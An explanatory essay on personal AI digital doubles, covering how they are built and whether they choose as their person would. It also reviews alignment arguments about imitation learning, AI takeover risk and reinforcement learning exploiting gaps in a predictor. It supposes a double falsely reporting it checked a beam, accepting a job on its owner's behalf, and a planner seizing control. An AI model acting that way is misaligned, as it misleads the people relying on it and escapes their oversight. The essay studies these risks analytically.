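# Personal AI digital doubles: whether they choose as their person would, and whether they can be made to drift

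## What a personal digital double is and what it can copy

A personal digital double is an AI model built from one person's records to answer, write or act as that person. The records can be almost anything the person has left behind, such as emails, chat messages, interviews or survey answers. Researchers usually call the double a "digital twin", a term borrowed from engineering, where it means a computer model of a particular machine. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it is given. Social scientists question doubles in place of survey respondents, consultants rent theirs out to clients, and some executives let theirs talk to staff.

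Jeremy Allaire is one of those executives. He runs Circle, which issues a stablecoin (a digital currency tied to the value of an ordinary one). According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he built his double with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and gave it his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. At first it only helped him with drafts. He was impressed by how well it captured the way he thinks and writes, so he opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can now try an idea on the "Jeremy Allaire skill" before they bring it to him. This second use is riskier because, although Allaire can check whether he would have written a draft, an employee who drops a proposal because the skill gave a negative response has acted on a judgement that he never made and may never hear about.

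An assistant can know a great deal about its user without being a double. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "personalized" agents, which are tools fitted to a user, from "personal" agents, which replicate the user. A travel assistant that remembers that its owner hates early flights is personalized, while a program that answers the owner's sister as the owner would is personal. *Work Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for professional work. Two analysts can read the same records and reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions or accept different tradeoffs. A double of one analyst could therefore copy her faithfully and still give worse advice than a good general-purpose model.

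### How a double is made

Builders start from a base model, a general language model with nothing added about the person. The simplest way to add the person is to put their records into the model's instructions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. For one set of doubles, they pasted each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the instructions and told the model to imitate that individual. The transcript changes only the persona, the character that the model presents, and only while it is in the instructions. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, stay the same.

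The form of the records also affects a double's accuracy. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built doubles of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. When they used all the available material, every model they tried predicted survey answers more accurately from raw past questions and answers than from a written summary of the person.

Ten years of someone's messages will often be too long to paste into a prompt. A system can instead use retrieval, which keeps the records outside the model and fetches the few that most resemble each new question. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an archive of 72,652 private messages from one volunteer's conversations and gave the model the five closest matches to each question. A store that also takes in new notes between sessions is a persistent memory. *YeasierAgent* (2026) describes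 a platform with this kind of memory, where a double accumulates context about its relationships as people use it. The model's weights still do not change, but the double's information about the person now depends on what the search finds and what has been added to the store since the start. For example, a search prompted by a question about a job offer might return five messages about salaries and miss the one about a sick parent.

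Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on the person's own records. Guo and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model because retraining all of it made the results substantially worse. What the model learns this way is spread across many weights, so nobody can find and correct one mistaken belief about the person, as they could with a note in a memory store.

The methods seem to copy different aspects of a person. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while retrieval and memory helped more on questions about opinions and preferences. The study had one volunteer, seven acquaintances as judges and a small model, so this is weak evidence. A plausible explanation is that training can pick up a habit of phrasing because it recurs in thousands of messages, while an opinion may appear in only three, which a search can find.

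With all of these methods, most of the double is still the base model. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, calls this part the "generative substrate" and lists it separately from the dispositions and memories that make up the person. The substrate supplies general knowledge, habits of reasoning and a sense of what a normal answer looks like. It also fills the gaps in the copy, which are unavoidable because every double is, as Kinzinger and Hartmann put it, "by design a lossy representation". *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that, in tests on personality questionnaires, models often stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers, even where their average error was low. If most people score near the middle of a scale, a double that always answers near the middle will seldom be far off, even though it has copied nothing specific to its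 person.

### Style, decisions and values

Guo and colleagues asked whether the volunteer was more drawn to the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The double made by fine-tuning alone gave a believable chat reply but didn't choose. It said that the question was tough and that both had their appeal, then asked the same question back.

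A weightier decision of the same sort shows how a double could copy some things about a person and miss others. A firm in Rotterdam has offered Nora Keane, a fictional structural engineer in Cork, a job at a third more pay. She writes short emails with no greeting and a dry joke near the end. She has already refused two jobs abroad, and she will refuse this one because her father is losing his memory and she wants the years he has left to be as calm as possible. She has hardly ever put that reason in writing.

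A double fine-tuned on Keane's sent mail could copy her style but still get her decisions wrong. For example, it might accept a better-paid job in Rotterdam in a four-line email that jokes about the lack of hills. Her sister would be sure Keane wrote it, but the decision to accept would come from the base model's general tendency to predict that people take better-paid work.

Suppose a builder gives the model only her employment history. This double finds two refusals and writes a third, in a formal three-paragraph letter saying that Keane dislikes moving. It gets the decision right. But if the Rotterdam firm offered to let her work from Cork, Keane would probably say yes, and this double might well still refuse, because it has learned the pattern in her past answers but not the reason for it.

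A double could also have her values right and still choose wrongly. Its memory is full of notes about her father, and like her, it wants him to have peace of mind. It works out that the extra pay would cover a full-time carer, so it accepts the job, in stiff official prose. It would have declined if it had known that strangers in the house terrify him.

Style fidelity is how closely a double's wording and manner resemble the person's. Decision fidelity is how often, or how nearly, its choices match the person's own in the same situations. A double shares the person's values if it has the same aims, including in situations where nobody has observed what the person does. Only a double that shared Keane's values would give her answer to the Cork arrangement for the same reason she would.

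Researchers have mostly tested for the first two. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for doubles, divides fidelity into what a person says (opinions, memories, reasoning) and how they say it (vocabulary, tone, sentence structure). Consistency of opinion is the closest of these to values, but an opinion that Keane has already voiced is part of her record, and it may not show what she would want in a new situation. Brunet groups values, style and traits together as "dispositions", a category too broad to describe a double that sounds like Keane but takes the job. Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that making doubles talk more like their owners did not make simulated first conversations better at predicting how much the real people liked each other.

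### Learning from what a person did

Fine-tuning on someone's records is usually a form of imitation learning, which trains a model to produce the action a demonstrator would take in the same situation. To prepare their archive, for example, Guo and colleagues merged messages that the same sender wrote within two minutes of each other, then paired messages with replies using a five-minute window. Each pair gives a situation *s* (the message that came in) and an action *a* (what the volunteer wrote back). Standard training then adjusts the weights θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log P<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) over all the pairs. Du and colleagues set doubles much the same task, giving them a person's history and something new to respond to, and asking them to come as close as possible to the response the person would have given. A builder who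 relies on instructions or retrieval doesn't train the model on the person's records, but can judge its output by the same standard.

That formula doesn't include why the person acted. Keane's reason can affect the result only as far as it shows in what she did. If dislike of moving and care for her father would have led to the same recorded actions, the data give no basis for choosing between them. Another problem is that most of the recorded actions are messages. Keane's archive might hold thousands of replies and two refusals of a job abroad, so the training data would contain many examples of her style and almost none of this decision.

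Any measure of decision fidelity also has to allow for people answering the same question differently at different times. Test-retest consistency is how well a person's answers match their earlier answers to the same questions. Park and colleagues asked participants the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, participants repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time, while the best of the doubles that worked from instructions alone matched them 72.8% of the time. People can be inconsistent because they misread questions, have no settled opinion, or change their minds. Some studies therefore divide a double's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a double matches 60 answers in 100 and the person repeats 80, its normalised accuracy is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the double matches the person's answers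 as often as the person repeats them.

That score can make a double seem more accurate than it is. If a person answers yes to a question nine times in ten, at random, two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a double that always says yes will match her 90% of the time. A double can therefore beat a person's self-consistency on a question while missing the fact that she sometimes says no. A decision like Keane's can't be retested at all, because she cannot face the Rotterdam offer a second time as though she had never answered it.

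### Predicting a person and acting for one

Park and colleagues' doubles are research instruments. If one double in a thousand gets a yes-or-no answer wrong, the estimated share of yes answers moves by a tenth of a percentage point, and errors in opposite directions cancel. When the errors all lean the same way, a researcher can correct the overall estimate by collecting real answers from some of the participants and measuring how far off the doubles are. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) discusses such calibration methods, which reduce the number of human respondents needed only if the doubles' answers are informative about the question being studied. The standard for a single double can therefore be fairly loose. Kinzinger and Hartmann ask for behaviour that one could have observed in a *similar* person, which may be enough for market research.

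It would not be enough for Keane. If her double mistakenly accepts the job by email, the error isn't averaged out. The firm turns away its other candidates, her present employer may hear of it, and she has to go back on a promise made in her name. She also learns of the mistake only afterwards, whereas the researcher could check beforehand.

Many doubles now used in business fall between these cases because they give advice. The double of Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management, holds about 100 conversations a day, and the people who consult it still make their own decisions. Other executives want their doubles to do more. Sam Liang, who runs the transcription company Otter, asked whether it could build a "Sam Bot" to attend meetings for him, Axios reported. *Work Agents* recommends that when a double's analysis passes to someone else's software, a record of its assumptions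 and the authority behind it be sent with it. Brunet proposes a "delegate", a partial copy that has one task and a limited life, and that ends by handing back a short account of itself. That would limit the damage from a bad copy, but the person would be checking the delegate's work against the delegate's own report.

How much authority a double should have depends on what it has copied, and there are four views on this. The most hopeful is that a sufficiently accurate copy of Keane does only what she would do, which leaves no further question about its values. Others reply that a model can predict a person's choices without sharing her values, as it would if it forecast Keane's refusal without caring in any sense about her father. A more sceptical view is that Keane has no fixed set of choices to copy, because what she would choose depends partly on how and when she is asked. Some think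 accuracy matters less than control, because a double serves whoever supplies and hosts it, which for many people will be a software company or their employer.

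## The view that an accurate copy does only what its person would do

If Keane's double always did what she would do, it would repeat her mistakes but add none of its own. People who hold this view think no one needs more than this from a double, and that it would make no practical difference whether the double cared about her father.

AI safety researchers developed the idea for the larger problem of building very capable AI that does not turn against its users. Paul Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. A user is never literally in an AI system's place, so Christiano imagines the user operating the system by remote control and producing outputs in the same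 format. This is easy to imagine for a double that answers email, because Keane writes emails too. When the person is bad at the task, he suggests copying a person who has AI help.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) use this view to argue that imitators probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept everyone's death if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one. But a good imitator is by definition hard to tell from a human, and training pushes imitators towards that. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, pushes towards competence rather than likeness, and they think it could produce dangerous long-term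 planners.

The first step of their argument is weaker than it looks. No human has ever had the option of total control, so history doesn't show what people would do with that option, and some would surely take it. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is harder to dispute because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out.

Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, applies the idea to a single person. He imagines a computer emulation of someone's brain that runs faster than the original. It would be more capable than the person, and he thinks it would still care about them. He hopes to get something similar by training a model to imitate one person, using recordings of their brain activity to make prediction easier. But he suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default, and he recommends training the imitator from scratch so that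 it doesn't begin much smarter than its person. Builders of current doubles go against this advice when they start from a general language model.

In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, Wyeth adds that the copy must keep acting like the person in new circumstances and over long runs. He calls faithful imitation "kind of alignment-complete", meaning that anyone who achieved it would have solved the whole problem of getting AI to pursue its user's aims. On that reading, the hopeful view is true almost by definition, and the hard part is making a copy that accurate.

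### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Keane's double will eventually face a choice unlike anything in her records. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator for such cases. It acts alone when it is confident about what the person (the "demonstrator" in the paper) would do, and otherwise it asks.

The imitator begins with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each hypothesis is a complete rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation, and each has a starting weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the hypotheses that predicted the action well gain weight and the others lose it. Before each decision the imitator ranks the hypotheses and keeps the leading ones. A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small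 number that the designer chooses. For each action *a*, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis *h* gives it:

P(imitator chooses *a* alone) = min<sub>h</sub> P<sub>h</sub>(*a*)

When the hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose Keane's double has two leading hypotheses about her. The first is that she turns down foreign firms, and the second is that she stays close to her father. For the Rotterdam job, the first gives a 95% chance of refusal and the second gives 90%. The double has a 90% chance of refusing, a 5% chance of accepting and a 5% chance of asking her. If the firm offers to let her work from Cork, the first hypothesis gives a 90% chance of refusal, but the second gives only 20%. The double then has a 20% chance of refusing, a 10% chance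 of accepting and a 70% chance of asking her.

Taking the lowest figure makes the method cautious. As long as the true hypothesis is among the leaders, the double is never more likely to choose an action without asking Keane than she would be to choose it herself. She may also choose that action when the double asks her, but even counting those cases, the total chance of the action in any one decision is at most twice what it would be if she were deciding herself.

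That excess can compound over many decisions, and the main theorem, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call "Preserving Unlikeliness", limits how far. For any event that the demonstrator would have been very unlikely to bring about, the theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that the imitator brings it about while the true hypothesis stays among the leading hypotheses. This limit approaches zero as the demonstrator's own chance does, but slowly, because it depends on the cube of a logarithm. For extremely rare events, squaring the demonstrator's probability (from one in a billion to one in a billion billion, say) divides the limit by only about eight.

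An imitator that always asked would satisfy this trivially, so they also prove that the questions become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is finite, so it cannot keep asking at a steady rate for ever. If *w* is the starting weight of the true hypothesis, the probability that this hypothesis always stays among the leading ones is at least 1 − α/*w*. If *w* is 0.1 and α is 0.001, that probability is at least 99%.

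They also ran a small simulation. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and tells a restaurant team what each of three fussy clients wants tonight by answering yes or no to four questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client leaves when the pattern of recommendations is clearly wrong. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses about the demonstrator's habits. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. A client needs a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with about one request in 25. This is much better than the theorem guarantees, although the simulated demonstrator was simple and one of the hypotheses described her exactly.

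### What the guarantee assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the list of hypotheses includes one that is exactly right, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is infeasible in many settings. Agreement among the hypotheses is a sign of accuracy only if one of them is right. If every hypothesis on the list were some version of "Keane turns down foreign firms", the leading hypotheses would agree about the Cork offer and the double would refuse it without asking.

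The designer also has to set α well below the starting weight of the true hypothesis. Nobody knows that weight, and the paper that proves the theorem offers no general guidance on estimating it. A smaller α is safer because more hypotheses count as leading, but it produces more questions.

The third condition, which they call fairness, is that the world and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Keane's sister would break this condition if she learned that a double was writing some of the emails and began to answer them differently.

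Christiano doubted that the number of questions would be manageable. Commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post announcing the result, he described a case where a different wrong hypothesis makes a prediction that conflicts with the rest at each decision. The imitator then has to ask every time, and each answer eliminates only one hypothesis. The number of questions is inversely proportional to the true hypothesis's starting weight, and that weight would be astronomically small for a hypothesis as detailed as a whole person. Cohen agreed about the arithmetic but thought the case "preposterous" as a picture of the real world, where a single observation usually eliminates a large share of the wrong hypotheses.

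Cohen's answer seems right for a personal double's everyday decisions, since an ordinary week of Keane's email would rule out many wrong ideas about her. Job offers are too rare for that, so such a double would keep asking her about them for years. She would probably want that, but it means the guarantee comes largely from handing the difficult decisions back to her.

### How present language models differ

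A language model has one set of weights and gives one set of predictions. In the same discussion, Christiano compared training a neural network to searching for the single best hypothesis, and expected efficient systems to run one hypothesis most of the time. When a system runs only one hypothesis, there is no disagreement to prompt a question. A builder could train several doubles of Keane and compare their predictions, but this would cost several times as much. If all the doubles came from the same base model, they would also share its gaps, and might all predict that she takes the better-paid job.

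Researchers also can't simply build the asking imitator at full scale. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues call it intractable in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), and say that researchers lack the tools to test it as the foundation for a language model.

Present language models are also no longer pure imitators. Developers first train them to predict human text and then use reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence of P from Q is

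D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*a*) ln [P(*a*) / Q(*a*)]

with the sum taken over all actions *a*. When it uses natural logarithms, as here, the unit is the nat. A divergence of zero means the two sets are identical.

The order of P and Q matters. Suppose Keane would never promise an employer a start date before talking to her sister, and her double does so 1% of the time. The divergence of Keane from the double is ln(1/0.99), only about 0.01 nats. The divergence of the double from Keane is infinite, because the double sometimes does something to which she gives zero probability. Ordinary imitation training reduces the first figure, so it penalises a model mainly for giving low probability to what the person does, and hardly at all for occasionally doing what the person never would. For a copy to do *only* what its person would do, the second figure must be small. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorem limits the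 second figure, which is why their imitator has to ask.

In an unfamiliar situation, even an ideal predictor has to leave some probability on acts the person would never choose, because it lacks the information to exclude them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can find these acts and, if they bring high reward, make them common while incurring only a small penalty. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. They tested part of this by applying reinforcement learning to Mixtral, an openly available language model. The predictor tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained system exploited that. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. A double is likely to have a milder and more common version of this problem. Its base model has habits that earned reward in training, such as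 being agreeable, and they can show up wherever Keane's records don't settle what she would do.

### The robot that does best by failing

Christiano's objection to his own copycat is that people and machines have different abilities. Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about 3 seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to succeed, but it can knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failure.

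Anyone would want the slow success. By the natural measures of imitation, though, the robot does best if it fails every time:

| Measure | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing in one attempt | 5% | 0% |
| Divergence of the robot from the person | ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats | infinite |
| Best possible accuracy of a judge who sees one attempt and guesses who made it | 97.5% | 100% |

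The person fails one time in twenty, so a robot that always fails has a divergence of ln 20. The person never succeeds slowly, so the formula divides by zero for a slow success, and even one in a thousand attempts would make the robot's divergence infinite.

Measuring the divergence of the person from the robot instead doesn't favor the slow robot. That divergence is infinite for both robots, because neither ever produces the quick success. A real model would give the quick success some tiny probability, which would make the divergence finite. Training would then put all the remaining probability on failure, because the person's record contains failures but no slow successes.

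Doubles have the same difficulty. Colleagues often ask Keane whether a beam can carry extra load. Nineteen times in twenty she opens the drawings, checks and replies, and otherwise she says she has no time. A double that can't open the drawings can't do what she usually does. If it replied honestly, it would resemble her most by always saying it had no time. The useful reply is "I can't see the drawings, so please ask Nora", which she has never written. Unlike the robot, a language model can also falsely write that it has checked and the beam is fine, and a colleague may then add the load. If the measure compares only the wording of messages, this reply is the best imitation.

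Christiano concluded that the copycat carries no guarantee after all, because its behaviour depends on how it approximates a person it can't match exactly. He thought the most obvious remedy was to go back to maximising something. A system could infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A sensible rater would score the slow success highly. But the system would then be searching for whatever scores best, and the reason for preferring imitation was to avoid the dangers of that search.

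Christiano proposed another remedy in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, where the person makes the task easier to copy. An AI system he calls Eva watches the person and the machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine is rewarded only for passing as the person. The person must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for the machine. In the block-stacking example, the person would learn to stack slowly, giving the robot a successful example it could match. Because the procedure doesn't reward the machine for results in the world, Christiano thought a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. However, the machine learns only what both can do in the same way, so if one can only walk and the other can only crawl, they have no shared way to move.

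This would be awkward for a personal double, because its records already exist and Keane didn't write them with a copy in mind. She could make new ones, perhaps by answering a few hundred questions using only the information the double will have, and saying so when that isn't enough. The double would then copy how Keane behaves when she is teaching it, which is probably safer than copying her ordinary email but would make the double less like her.

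Cohen did not consider the blocks much of a problem. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online post and discussion, he argued that a good enough predictor will learn any human ability that it is able to learn. He said that wanting it to stack the blocks anyway is just wanting safe AI to be more capable. That is a fair answer if the only aim is to avoid disaster, since a robot that drops blocks is harmless. It is less satisfactory to someone who relies on her double to answer colleagues' questions about beams.

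### Copying a planner

The next objection applies even where the machine has all the person's abilities. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) pointed out that people make decisions by planning. A flexible model that favours simple explanations should therefore learn something like planning when it learns to imitate decisions, but it is unlikely to plan exactly as the person does. For example, the person might look only a limited distance ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. An unlimited planner with slightly wrong aims would have reason to seek whatever helps with almost any aim, so it could be dangerous even though nobody trained it to pursue any aim. Krueger was unsure how serious this problem was, noting that the errors might be harmless and that builders could use only models that don't plan.

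Cohen replied to him in the *Just Imitate Humans?* discussion that a superhuman planner with almost any goal would try to take over the world or do something equally drastic. The people in the training data don't do this, so the data rule out the hypothesis of a superhuman planner almost at once, leaving human-like planning for roughly human goals. Krueger called this "a very good argument", but he was thinking of neural networks, which may not weigh hypotheses in such an orderly way. He imagined that a network might discover planning in a sudden "aha" moment and learn the human limits only later, and that the time in between would be dangerous.

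In their later paper, Cohen and Hutter answer a version of the argument based on the claim that doing something optimally is a simpler idea than doing it as a human would. They reply that a predictor has to account for all its data, and that it would be "curiously cumbersome" to suppose that people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few. If a small correction would make the optimiser a better model of a human, an advanced learning algorithm would probably make it.

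This works well against a planner that seizes power, because such a planner would look very different from the people in the data, but it works much less well when the double has only missed a small limit on a preference. Keane's records fit "refuses jobs abroad" just as well as "refuses jobs abroad while her father is alive", so training to fit them would not correct a double that had learned the first. After her father's death, that double would keep refusing offers she might be glad to take.

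The work with Bengio gives a more general account of this problem. Any hypothesis about a person has a twin, a second hypothesis that matches it until some new kind of event and then follows a different plan. Records from before the event can't separate the two. The twin starts with less weight only because it takes longer to describe. If describing the event and the new plan takes 20 extra bits, the twin has about a millionth of the original's weight (2<sup>−20</sup>), however many of these records there are. A weight that small rarely affects a pure imitator, so this is compatible with what Cohen and Hutter say about cumbersome hypotheses. The twin matters more once reinforcement learning starts to favour it. In Keane's case the true rule is the longer one, because it mentions her father, so a preference for simplicity favours the wrong rule.

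### Acting out a character

Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument they draw from a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen. In their reconstruction, a model trained to imitate human writing comes to treat its recent outputs as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and it continues the text as it predicts such a story would continue. The AI in that story takes control and kills everyone, so the model does too. Cohen and Hutter say Branwen thinks this scenario is plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

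Cohen and Hutter reply first that the training data really did come from humans on Earth, so that explains the text better than this hypothesis does, unless someone deliberately starts the story, as people did with a program called ChaosGPT. Their second reply is that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world. An author can write that the AI seized the power grid, but not the exact sequence of commands that would do it. If the author, or a good imitation of the author, wrote such a story in a document connected to the internet, nothing would happen.

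The second reply is strong, but it depends on the act being too difficult for the author, and accepting a job isn't difficult. If the text given to a double reads like the part of a story where the heroine finally leaves home, a good continuation is a warm email to Rotterdam saying yes. That email accepts the job in the real world, just as it does in the story.

Their first reply is also somewhat weaker for doubles. A builder who tells a model to imitate Keane has deliberately given it a character to play, and the model has to work out from limited material what that character is like. It draws on her emails, but also on everything the base model learned in training about how engineers in their forties talk, how daughters of sick parents behave and, if the instructions mention it, how an AI copy of a person acts. The worry then is that the double may settle on a character slightly different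 from Keane and make that character's choices, not that it will take itself for a supervillain.

Cohen and Hutter rebut four other arguments, most of which involve a goal-seeking process that arises inside a good predictor and takes over its output.

### Extinction and fidelity to one person

Even if all their replies succeed, they show only that an advanced imitator of humans probably won't cause human extinction, which is all Cohen and Hutter claim. They want regulators to restrict long-term planners without burdening safer systems. A perfect copy of Keane's neighbour would be safe in this sense, so a double could be safe and still be useless to her. It could take the Rotterdam job, fall out with her sister and give away her savings, since humans have done all of these things.

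Their argument is strong because no human has ever performed the act in question, so the evidence against it applies even to a rough copy of people in general. Similar reasoning can protect Keane, but only where her own record is just as one-sided and covers many cases. Suppose she has written to clients 2,000 times and never discussed another client's building. If those occasions were independent and typical of future ones, they rule out any rate of indiscretion above about 0.15%, at the 95% confidence level. A double that gossiped about clients would then clearly be a bad copy. By the same calculation, her two refusals of jobs abroad rule out only an acceptance rate above 78%.

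## The view that predicting a person is not sharing their values

A con artist who had read all of Keane's email could correctly predict that she would answer any urgent message about her father within minutes, and use that prediction to rob her. Because predicting someone is useful for almost any purpose, some people think an accurate double need not share its person's values at all. They argue that matching someone's choices doesn't settle what the choices were for, and that this starts to matter once the double has to do more than repeat them. They can hold this view without claiming that the double has picked up aims of its own.

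### One set of choices, many possible aims

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π, the complete list of what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. An observer who knew the whole policy could predict the person perfectly, but would still have to work out which planner and which reward function produced it.

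Suppose Keane would refuse the Rotterdam job but accept a slightly better-paid one in Cork. The table shows each option's reward, between −1 and 1, under a reward function R and under its opposite, −R.

| Offer | Her choice | R, accept | R, refuse | −R, accept | −R, refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, a third more pay | Refuse | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Cork, slightly more pay | Accept | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

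A planner that always picks the option with the highest R refuses Rotterdam and accepts Cork, and so does a planner that always picks the option with the lowest −R. Keane's choices therefore fit both a person who wants to stay near her father and succeeds, and a person who wants to get away from him and fails every time. She might also want nothing, with a reward of zero for every option and a planner that simply contains her two answers. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner's choices don't have to depend on it.

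Watching Keane for longer wouldn't help, because the maximiser of R and the minimiser of −R make the same choices in every situation. For the same reason, the difference doesn't matter for a double that only copies her, but it does if she wants the double to correct her mistakes or find her a better job than she would have found herself. A double that took −R to be her aim and pursued it competently would send her to Rotterdam. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever such a system does, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall. Without an assumption about the planner, nobody can rule out that this reward function is the person's own.

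Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, barely distinguishes a person's aims from their opposite. Most people would dismiss the idea that Keane wants to abandon her father and keeps failing, and an obvious reason is that it seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By that measure the two explanations are almost equally simple, because a programmer can turn a program for the sensible pair into one for the perverse pair by reversing both the planner and the reward function, which takes a few extra characters.

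The pair in which Keane wants nothing is an even bigger problem, because it needs only a description of her behaviour, which every pair has to reproduce anyway. A sensible pair also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, people offered different amounts for goods after looking at the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's aims would have to include the size of every such bias, so a preference for simplicity would favour the pair in which Keane wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the perverse pairs are short in any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture, from examples like this experiment, that the sensible pair is longer.

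Real cases can have the same structure without seeming absurd. In their poker example, Alice holds a full house, and Bob, who has been betting confidently, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She might call because she wants his money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her reasoning is sensible either way, even though the two aims are opposites in this hand.

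Alice's friends could probably tell her motive from how she plays other hands. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but say people can do it because they already share "normative assumptions" about what humans want and how they go wrong. Their result implies that no amount of observation can supply these assumptions. They also suggest looking at how Alice reasons, since a calculation based on the cards suggests that her motive is money, while one based on Bob's manner suggests that it is Bob. Someone building a double can sometimes do this when the person has explained their decisions, but Keane hardly ever wrote down why she refused those jobs.

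### Should the double order the crisps?

People also do things they don't want to do. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and keeps the kitchen stocked. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry orders large bags instead, and then more of them. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

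Kleinberg and his co-authors call a task an "inversion problem" when its goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander has only the times sound takes to return, and needs the physics of sound in water to turn them into distances. Similarly, someone with a record of behaviour needs psychology to infer what the person wanted. A longer record of eating improves predictions of eating, but it doesn't show whether the person was glad to have eaten.

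Suppose Keane has the same trouble with crisps and lets her double do the shopping. If the double should do what she would do, what it buys depends on which of her actions it copies. She buys two small bags on Saturday mornings, so a double trained on her Saturday shopping would match her compromise without representing the reason for it. A double trained on the orders she makes from her phone at eleven at night would buy a large bag, and it would also be accurately copying something she does.

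Following the Saturday order because she made it calmly and with the whole week in mind rests on a normative assumption, though it seems right. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) make this assumption openly in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their model, one "self" reacts to whatever is in front of it and another thinks ahead, and they treat the second self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Whether anyone has such settled preferences is a separate dispute.

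Their model is about social media, but it also applies to crisps. Suppose Keane wants five handfuls on average, and each is worth 1.5 to her, while whatever else she would be doing is worth 1. She gains 0.5 from each, or 2.5 in all. Once she has had enough, she gets nothing from another handful, but each handful makes her take the next one automatically with probability *p*. On average she then eats *p*/(1 − *p*) handfuls that she doesn't want, and loses 1 on each. When *p* is 0.5, she eats six handfuls and gains 1.5 overall. When *p* is 0.8, she eats nine and loses 1.5. A system that only counts handfuls would treat the rise from six to nine as a sign that she likes the new crisps better. If she foresees the loss, she will stop buying crisps altogether. In the model, a platform's heaviest users can suddenly quit for the same reason.

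The same thing can happen with more important habits than snacking. *The Inversion Problem* cites evidence that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, so a program trained to reproduce their diagnoses learns the errors they make when tired along with their expertise. A double trained on Keane's archive would also learn from the emails she wrote when she was too tired to check the drawings. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone studying a new subject who keeps asking for direct answers. A double asking questions for that person would probably do the same.

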